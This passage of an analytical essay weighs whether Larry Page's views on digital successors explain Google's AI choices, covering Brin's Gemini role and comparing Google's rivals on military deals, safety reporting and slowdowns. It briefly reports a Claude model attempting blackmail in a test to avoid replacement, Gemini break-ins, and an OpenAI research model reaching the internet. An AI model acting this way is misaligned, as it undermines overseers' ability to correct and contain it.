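Pichai was chief executive when Google made all three decisions. He announced the 2018 principles himself, while Hassabis and Manyika announced the 2025 version. No one has reported who approved the Pentagon deal, but the staff addressed their letter to Pichai, and he had the authority to refuse it.

There is no report that Page or Brin had any part in dropping the weapons pledge or signing the 2026 deal. Brin's remarks in 2018 suggest that he might have approved of both. But his reason, that militaries are better off working with companies like Google, is common among people who have never thought about digital successors. It also doesn't fit the deal well, because Google gave up the say over military use that would make its involvement valuable.

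The episode is a better test of Page's reported views than most of Google's choices. In 2015, Tegmark heard Page worry that paranoia about AI would lead to a military takeover of it. If that fear guided Google, the company should have been unusually reluctant to let an army use its best model without keeping a veto, but it signed well before the deadline.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google had an 80% chance of signing if only ordinary business reasons mattered and a 60% chance if Page's fear carried weight. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that his views influence Google should then lower that to about 16% after Google signed. The change is small because Page had held no executive post for more than six years and may have stayed out of the decision.

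Page may also not regard the deal as a takeover, because Google still trains Gemini and decides what to build next, even though the Pentagon gained wide freedom to use it. The government wanted to use more AI with fewer restrictions, so it was not acting out of paranoia about the technology. Page could even have seen the deal as the safer choice if he thought that a company that refused might lose control of its technology altogether.

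Ordinary business reasons are enough to explain what Google did. Its rivals had accepted the same terms, and the government had just shown what it would do to a company that refused. Nobody has published the deal's value, so it is hard to say how much the revenue mattered.

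## What has Brin done since he returned to work on Gemini?

Brin has been much more visible than Page in Google's recent AI work. When the two gave up their executive posts in December 2019, Brin planned to relax and study physics in cafés. The pandemic closed the cafés, and in December 2025 he told a Stanford University audience that he had felt himself "spiraling" and getting less sharp. According to Briefly's *Sergey Brin, who came back to Google to work on Gemini*, a summary of a Business Insider story about the talk, he came back mostly because he missed technical work, joined the few employees who were back in Google's offices, and became involved in developing Gemini.

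The launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 made Brin's return more urgent for Google, which had led AI research for years but had no comparable product. By 2023 he was in the office three or four days a week, according to Fortune (2025). Kruppa and Seetharaman reported in *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2023) that he worked closely with the researchers building Gemini. He discussed details such as loss curves, which show how a model's performance changes during training. He also held weekly discussions of new research and helped hire sought-after researchers. He was still involved in February 2026, when Hassabis said that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

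Brin thinks Google lost its lead because it was too cautious. He said at Stanford that the company had underinvested in the transformer, which its own researchers published in 2017 and which nearly all of today's language models use. Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", he said, and OpenAI "ran with it". After that experience, he will probably be impatient with caution the next time. But he was describing a fear of embarrassment, and he may feel differently about dangers that could kill people.

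### Authority without a title

Brin has a board seat and about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, but neither lets him give orders to engineers. He seems to get things done through Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was DeepMind's chief technology officer until August 2026. Woo writes in *How Google’s New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere* that Brin turned to Kavukcuoglu when he needed something from the AI unit, such as an allocation of AI chips.

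Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in 2025, and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Over the following months, he became the central figure in Gemini's development with Brin's backing, a source told Cai (2026) for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people. A source also told Cai that Brin used his "implicit power" as co-founder to push resources toward the areas he cared about.

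The two men also work in the same room. Fischer (2026), in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini*, retells a Business Insider report based on accounts from eight current and former employees. They described a small converted staff kitchen in Mountain View that Brin uses as a sort of command centre. He and important members of the Gemini team have desks there, and groups working on the model's coding skills sit nearby. A chief executive in another building would find it hard to get the same access to the team.

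One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" but said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited Mountain View. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis because he was running a large organisation from another continent, while Brin could choose what to work on.

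At a June 2026 Q&A at AGI House, a Silicon Valley meeting place for AI developers, Brin said that people were exaggerating how much his presence had helped Gemini. According to the summary in *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026), he called himself a "rabble rouser" who pushes Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team. He is hard to ignore, though, because he can help replace the board.

### The February 2025 memo

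In late February 2025, Brin sent Gemini staff a memo containing his clearest known instructions. The *New York Times* reported it first, and The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* printed it in full. Brin wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google could win if it greatly intensified its efforts.

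In the memo's best-known advice, Brin called about 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and recommended being in the office at least every weekday. He warned that people who worked much more could burn out or lose creativity. He more harshly criticized the few who did the bare minimum, calling them unproductive and potentially "highly demoralizing to everyone else". The Verge noted that some employees saw irony in this, because Brin and Page had left the company just before the AI boom.

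Most of Brin's other advice would be ordinary at any software company. He wanted simple solutions, fast internal tools, clear responsibilities and many small experiments before any large one. He also wanted fewer reporting lines between countries and buildings, which might reasonably have worried London staff.

His first point was that "code matters most". He expected AGI to arrive through a takeoff, in which AI starts improving itself, at first with a lot of human help. Google's models therefore had to be good at writing code, including Google's own code, so that its engineers and scientists could use them to build the next models.

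None of the memo's nine headed points is about safety testing, security or keeping control of a system that improves itself, which is a striking omission because the memo predicts such a system. But the omission is weaker evidence of indifference to safety than it looks, because Brin was writing to model developers about productivity and other people at Google were responsible for safety. He had also raised safety worries in his founders' letter for 2017. The memo doesn't show what he would have given up to get what he asked for.

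### What did he mean by "nanny products"?

The memo's last point, headed "No punting", is the most direct evidence of Brin's attitude to safeguards. He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". A punt is an answer that avoids the question, such as a suggestion to try a web search instead. He wanted Google to make capable products and trust its users.

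The Verge thought Brin wanted Gemini's guardrails removed. heise's *Sweet spot* gives a narrower reading, that he meant products that filter content or refuse requests. This fits his wording better. Products can only seem "overrun" with filters if ordinary users often run into them, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot for dangerous help, such as with nerve gas. "Nanny" also suggests fussiness about things adults can decide for themselves.

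Brin also had a recent embarrassment to react to. In early 2024, Gemini's image generator had produced historical figures of implausible races, and he admitted that Google had "definitely messed up", according to Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (2024). The failure came from clumsy control of content, not from weapons or loss of control. His Stanford remark about chatbots that say dumb things concerns the same sort of problem.

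So he very probably meant content filters. Nothing in the memo suggests that he wanted to drop tests for dangerous abilities, weaken the protection of model weights, or stop monitoring models for deception. "Trust our users" isn't relevant to misalignment, where the threat comes from the model.

However, the two kinds of safeguard overlap in one place. Developers rely partly on refusals and filters to stop the few users who can't be trusted from using a model to build weapons or attack computer systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask Gemini about chemistry and ten of them want to poison someone. A filter that stops nine of the ten but wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will turn away about 10,000 harmless people. An executive who hears only their complaints may want to scrap the filter, which would let the nine through. A more accurate filter would let in most of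 the 10,000 and still stop the nine.

Brin didn't specify in the memo whether he wanted better filters or fewer. If his staff took it as a request for better ones, it did no harm to safety and may have helped, but if they took it as permission to remove filters wherever users complained, it could have weakened protection against misuse. No public report shows which filters Google changed because of the memo.

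### Coding and self-improving AI in 2026

A founder's wishes do not always settle things at Google. Brin told the Gemini team in writing that code mattered most, but the company was slow to follow his advice. An engineer told Nolan that Google failed to prioritise coding in the summer of 2025, a few months after the memo, because it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Brin admitted at AGI House a year later that Google had been late to focus on coding.

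The delay didn't seem to matter at first. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and was briefly ahead of every rival. Then OpenAI and Anthropic released better models. In April 2026, as Anthropic was previewing a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged DeepMind to move faster, according to Cai. One source said he had spent several months telling important staff to catch up with the frontier.

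That month Google also formed what The Information called a "strike team" to improve its coding models. Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. The team was particularly interested in models for Google's own engineers, which meant training them on the company's internal code. Longport's *Anthropic Closes In*, another summary of The Information's report, describes a new memo in which Brin told DeepMind staff to close the gap in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and to have Google's models write most of its code. Google was also trying to combine its scattered coding projects, according to Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026).

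Cai's source said Brin was pushing resources toward recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself without human intervention. A model that writes better training code helps build a better model, which then writes even better code. At AGI House, Brin defined AGI as AI that can improve itself, but acknowledged that other people use broader definitions.

This loop could leave less time for safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed to build the next by a fifth. The second would take 9.6 months and the fifth just under five. If people still needed two months to test each model for dangers, testing would grow from a sixth of the development time to about two fifths, and anyone in a hurry would be much more tempted to shorten it.

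Brin is urging staff toward an ability that Google's own Frontier Safety Framework lists as potentially dangerous. That doesn't break the rules, and there is no report of him asking anyone to loosen them. But he made a remark at AGI House that safety researchers could well have made: even Google doesn't "know exactly where the edges are" of what Gemini can do. (He was talking about how to write prompts.)

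Competition explains Brin's interventions better than any view about humanity's future does. He intervened more intensely when rivals pulled ahead, after ChatGPT in 2022 and again in the spring of 2026, and he talked about winning and catching up. Someone who mainly wanted digital successors to exist would have less reason to mind if Anthropic built them first, unless he thought Google's would be better. When someone at AGI House asked Brin what would come after AGI, he had no answer and said that everybody was focused on "accelerating the growth in AI right now".

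### Missed dates, then a burst of releases

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and said it would release the model the next month. Nolan counts three missed deadlines, though she gives dates for only two. The table lists them next to the releases that followed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 and briefly takes the lead |
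| May 2026 | Google promises Gemini 3.5 Pro for June |
| June and July 2026 | Google misses the June date and another in mid-July |
| 5 August 2026 | Google changes DeepMind's leadership, with 3.5 Pro still unreleased |
| About 1 October 2026 | Selected cybersecurity experts get Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October 2026 | Google makes Argon generally available |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon tops an independent ranking while only selected users can try it |
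| 18 November 2026 | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

Two sources told Cai that Google had delayed the model by two months because internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Three engineers told Nolan much the same. Google said in August that the model was in testing and admitted that it needed to get better at coding and at acting as an agent.

Cai's sources also described the problems behind this. Google didn't have enough computing power, and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed about how to use it, so coding didn't get enough. Four people blamed bureaucracy for Google releasing products more slowly than its rivals. Cai doesn't specify what "bureaucracy" covers, and it could include safety reviews as well as pointless meetings, so a manager who promises to cut it might be cutting either.

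By October, Oreskovic (2026) was describing a recovery in *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) counted four Google model releases in seven weeks and ranked Neon third in the world. The timing makes it uncertain whether Brin's pressure or the new management deserves credit. Google said before the end of the summer that it was already training Gemini 4, so much of the work must have begun under the old management. Brin had been pushing the team for months by then, but so had others who had seen the rankings.

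### The August reshuffle

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman, while Kavukcuoglu took over the daily work. Jeff Dean left with three other prominent engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found a research company called Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini's technical work with Noam Shazeer, who had gone to OpenAI in June, so Gemini lost all three of its technical leaders within about two months.

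Hassabis said he wanted to concentrate on the larger questions around AGI because it was now so close. Google did not blame the late models for the change. It said his move and Dean's departure were unconnected, despite the shared date, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* reported that day that Google had invested in Dean's company and agreed to supply it with computing power, which suggests a friendly parting.

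Senior people in Google's cloud business welcomed the new boss, whom they expected to focus Gemini more on products and ease arguments over scarce AI chips. Some insiders had complained that Hassabis put science before revenue and resisted projects that could have made money, but his allies at Google rejected this. In his memo about the change, Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work".

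According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, the *Financial Times* spoke to a dozen people familiar with the company and described the overhaul as consolidating power in California and cementing Brin's influence. Google denied that power was moving to California, telling Nolan that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would remain in London.

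The denial is accurate about where people live, but it is unconvincing on the question of who makes the decisions. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind, and he works in Mountain View, close to Brin. One of Cai's sources said some London leaders had already lost influence over Gemini. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent role, so nobody outside the company knows whether he asked for the change, approved it or only benefited from it.

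### What changed for safety?

No public report describes Google shortening a safety test because Brin wanted a model sooner. The most suspicious timing was in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card about a month after Brin told the team in a memo that the final race had begun. The memo may have added to the hurry, but Google would have been under pressure from OpenAI anyway, and nobody has reported that Brin was involved in the omission. In October 2026, when the company was moving even faster, it published a long safety report alongside Argon.

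The day after the reshuffle, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind and join Google's corporate structure. Cai doesn't name the teams. They probably didn't include the alignment and interpretability researchers, whose work is technical, and Anca Dragan was still presenting DeepMind's safety results in October. They could have included policy or ethics staff, though this is a guess about what "nontechnical" covers. If they did, the people who question risky contracts may now answer to managers further from the research.

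Three sources told Cai that people who worked for some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research that didn't directly help train Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams and projects. Some staff feared that DeepMind would have less protection from commercial interests, which could eventually affect safety research. No one has reported that Google cancelled any safety research.

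Computing power may matter more than the organisation chart. Google is short of AI chips, so any that Brin gets for self-improving AI must be taken from other uses. The safety teams also need chips for their experiments, but they don't have a co-founder who sits next to Kavukcuoglu, as Brin does. It is not known whether they have lost any chips.

The harm from long hours is better documented. One of Nolan's engineers had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that constant crunch burns people out. Tired people make more mistakes, including in safety tests, but there is no evidence that exhaustion caused any particular failure at Google.

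The long delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro shows that Google will hold back an important model despite pressure from a founder and investors, though it did so because the model wasn't good enough to compete. Google had a clearer safety purpose when it limited access to Argon for two weeks. It may have restricted Carbon to selected users for a similar reason, or because it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

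Nobody has described a case in which safety staff asked for more time and Brin argued against them. He would be in a strong position to win such an argument, because he supported the rise of the executive who has the final say.

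## Did companies with other leaders choose differently?

Nobody has reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft or Meta welcome the replacement of humanity. If these companies mostly made the same choices as Google, Page's opinion of digital successors isn't needed to explain what Google did. Five companies are far too few for a statistical comparison, but they give a rough idea of how an AI company behaves without a founder like Page.

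### Outside control over the lab

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outsiders more formal power than Google ever gave anyone over DeepMind.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose board could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. This supports Hassabis's doubt that a board would hold firm in a crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit can still appoint the directors.

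At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own the company's stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, as Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (October 2026). Page and Brin together have a similar share of the votes at Alphabet, but they can also use it to elect directors.

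The other three companies, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, look more like Google. Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. Microsoft has no controlling founder, but no outside body can veto its AI work either. Mustafa Suleyman, who demanded an independent board from Google in 2014, now runs an AI unit at Microsoft, and there is no public sign that he has obtained such a board there.

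Timing explains much of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted outside control when they were young and had little to lose. Google would have had to give up power over a lab it had already bought, which would be hard for any owner.

Google has since promised a weaker kind of outside check. On 29 September 2026, Pichai signed a voluntary accord at the White House with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee at each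 company to read the auditors' reports.

Less than four months earlier, Alphabet's shareholders had rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's Audit Committee. Pichai may have come to see such oversight as useful, or he may have found it hard to be the only chief executive at the White House who refused to sign. An auditor that a company chooses and pays is also much less threatening than a board with a veto.

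### Military use

OpenAI and Meta relaxed their rules on military work before Google did. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Meta prohibited military use of its downloadable Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Google dropped its weapons pledge three months later. Microsoft had no such ban. When its staff objected to an army contract for headsets in February 2019, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected.

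Anthropic had never refused military work, and from late 2024 it supplied its model Claude for use on classified networks through Palantir, a defence software company. But it did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it kept both limits when the Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's models were too unreliable to run weapons without a human, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do with data the government can buy.

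On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March.

In 2018, Google promised not to build AI that directly facilitates injury. That pledge was stricter than Anthropic's limits, since Anthropic objected only to weapons that work without a human in control. Eight years later, Google's position was much looser than Anthropic's.

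OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Altman said he shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. Critics accused it of taking advantage of a rival's trouble, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, OpenAI added wording on surveillance of Americans.

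The comparison with OpenAI is the least flattering one for Google. OpenAI had already shown that the Pentagon would accept a supplier that kept control of its own filters. Google signed two months later and reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. Google may have bargained less hard, or the Pentagon may have become less flexible. Neither contract is public in full, so outsiders can't be sure how different they are.

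xAI also agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose, and there is no public sign that it asked for limits. Musk had signed the same 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons as Hassabis and Jeff Dean. He is also Page's chief critic on the subject of human survival. If Musk's company could accept terms like these, Google's acceptance is hardly evidence that its founders care less about humans than he does.

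Microsoft also accepted similar language, though it had enforced a limit on a foreign army in September 2025. It cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Refusing an ally's army is much easier for Microsoft than refusing the government that regulates it. Meta is not known to have signed a classified deal in that period. It could not have blocked military uses of Llama in practice, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without Meta's help.

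If Amazon and Nvidia are included, five of the six other suppliers (83%) accepted this kind of language and only Anthropic refused. That share is close to the invented 80% chance that a company with ordinary business motives would sign. But the six decisions were not independent, because each company knew that its rivals were signing, and those that signed after February had seen what happened to Anthropic.

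Anthropic survived its refusal. Seven months after Trump told agencies to drop the company, he and Amodei signed the White House accord together. Google could not have known in April that this would happen, and it had more government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about. Still, Anthropic took the risk with far less money than Google had.

### Safety reporting at release

The best year for comparing the companies' reporting habits is 2025. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model, so a company that reports on time may now only be obeying the law.

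Anthropic published a long system card, its name for a model card, on the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The card included embarrassing results. In one test, the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. OpenAI usually published on time too, but not always. In February 2025, its research agent, deep research, came out about three weeks before the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

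xAI did worse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. A short model card followed about six weeks later. Meta published a model card with Llama 4 in April 2025, but the card said little about the results of its tests for weapons risks. Microsoft mostly sold other companies' best models at the time, so it had no comparable release.

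Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late. OpenAI's delay with deep research was similar, and xAI's with Grok 4 was twice as long. OpenAI's lapse was arguably less serious, because at first only subscribers to its most expensive plan could use deep research, while anyone could soon use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. But a company can publish late even when its leader worries about human extinction, since Musk's xAI had the longest delay of the three.

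### Slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reported in *Freiner l'IA ?* that Meta and Nvidia rejected the plan.

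Google's inclusion among the four seems to rest on Hassabis's post. He was no longer running Google DeepMind by then, and Google began a rapid series of Gemini 4 releases about three weeks later. Anthropic also kept releasing models. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) notes that, as of 10 November, Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Only OpenAI is known to have paused training that autumn. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company announced a two-week pause on 18 August of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now runs frontier training without live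 internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

There is no public record of Google doing anything similar, though it had a comparable reason to after Gemini's break-ins in May 2026. It may have paused something privately, since it didn't disclose the break-ins for months. No reports link the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro to safety, and the restricted access to Argon slowed a release rather than any training.

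OpenAI stopped its most valuable work and told the public, and Google has no equivalent to point to. But OpenAI's two pauses don't prove that it is more careful than Google. They lasted less than a month in total, and a company that has to stop because a model got online has failed to contain that model.

The other companies have done less than their leaders' words might suggest. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause the training of giant models for six months, and he founded xAI the same month. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to run away from human control, but Microsoft has not reported having to do so. Anthropic restricted a preview of Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking skills. That was more like Google's handling of Argon than a pause in training.

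### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Yet those three had all made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, as Technomedia points out.

Developers who sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, and to work on clear governance with independent oversight. The signatories as a group commit to sharing information about serious incidents.

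Some of these promises would have been awkward for Google. Its release rules give outsiders no vote, and it had been slow to disclose Gemini's break-ins. But the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, so Google could have signed and changed very little. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

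Google doesn't appear to have given a reason for staying out. It may not have taken part in the talks, since Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) does not include Google among the seven AI companies whose leaders attended. The US government joined the meeting without signing, and Google may have wanted to avoid annoying it, but that can't be the whole explanation because three other large American developers signed. Google may also have thought the White House accord was enough, or its lawyers may have disliked the promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

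None of these possible reasons involves digital successors. Musk's company didn't sign either, although he has warned about human extinction for more than a decade. Google could still sign, because the declaration was open to new endorsements when the Prime Minister of Canada published *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

### Google beside its rivals

| Company | Outside control | Military use | Safety reporting in 2025 | Slowing down | Signed Paris Call |
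|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | Signed classified deal, April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro card about three weeks late | Hassabis backed the idea; no known pause | No |
| OpenAI | Non-profit appoints the board | Signed classified deal, February 2026 | Usually on time, with one card late and one missing | Paused some training in August and September 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Trust elects most of the board | Kept two limits, February 2026 | On time | Called for a slowdown; no known pause | Yes |
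| xAI | None | Signed classified deal, February 2026 | Grok 4 card about six weeks late | Musk backed the idea; no known pause | No |
| Microsoft | None | Accepted similar terms in 2026 | No comparable release | Promised to stop a runaway system; no known pause | Yes |
| Meta | None | Opened Llama to the US military, November 2024 | Short card, on time | Rejected the plan | No |

The table makes the companies look more independent than they are. They compete for the same researchers and customers, deal with the same government and copy each other's policies. If one company drops a safeguard and this pushes the rest to follow, several similar choices may have only one cause.

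It is also unclear whether the other leaders disagree with Page. Altman thinks people will have to merge with machines, and Musk now doubts that humans can control superintelligence. Some may be more comfortable with digital successors than they admit. If so, their companies are a poor guide to how an AI company acts when its leader doesn't hold such views. The leaders may also exaggerate their worries, since a reputation for caution can attract staff and reassure regulators.

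Google's wealth makes its record look somewhat worse. Advertising pays for its AI work, while OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, so Google should be able to bear a month's delay more easily. If its leaders cared as much about safety as its rivals' leaders do, one would expect Google to be more cautious than those rivals, but it is somewhere in the middle. However, Google also has an older business to protect, and an angry government has more ways to hurt it.

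On each of these choices, at least one company without a leader known to favour digital successors did much the same as Google or worse. Page's views therefore aren't needed to explain Google's conduct, though they could still have influenced it. Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's pauses show that Google had other options.
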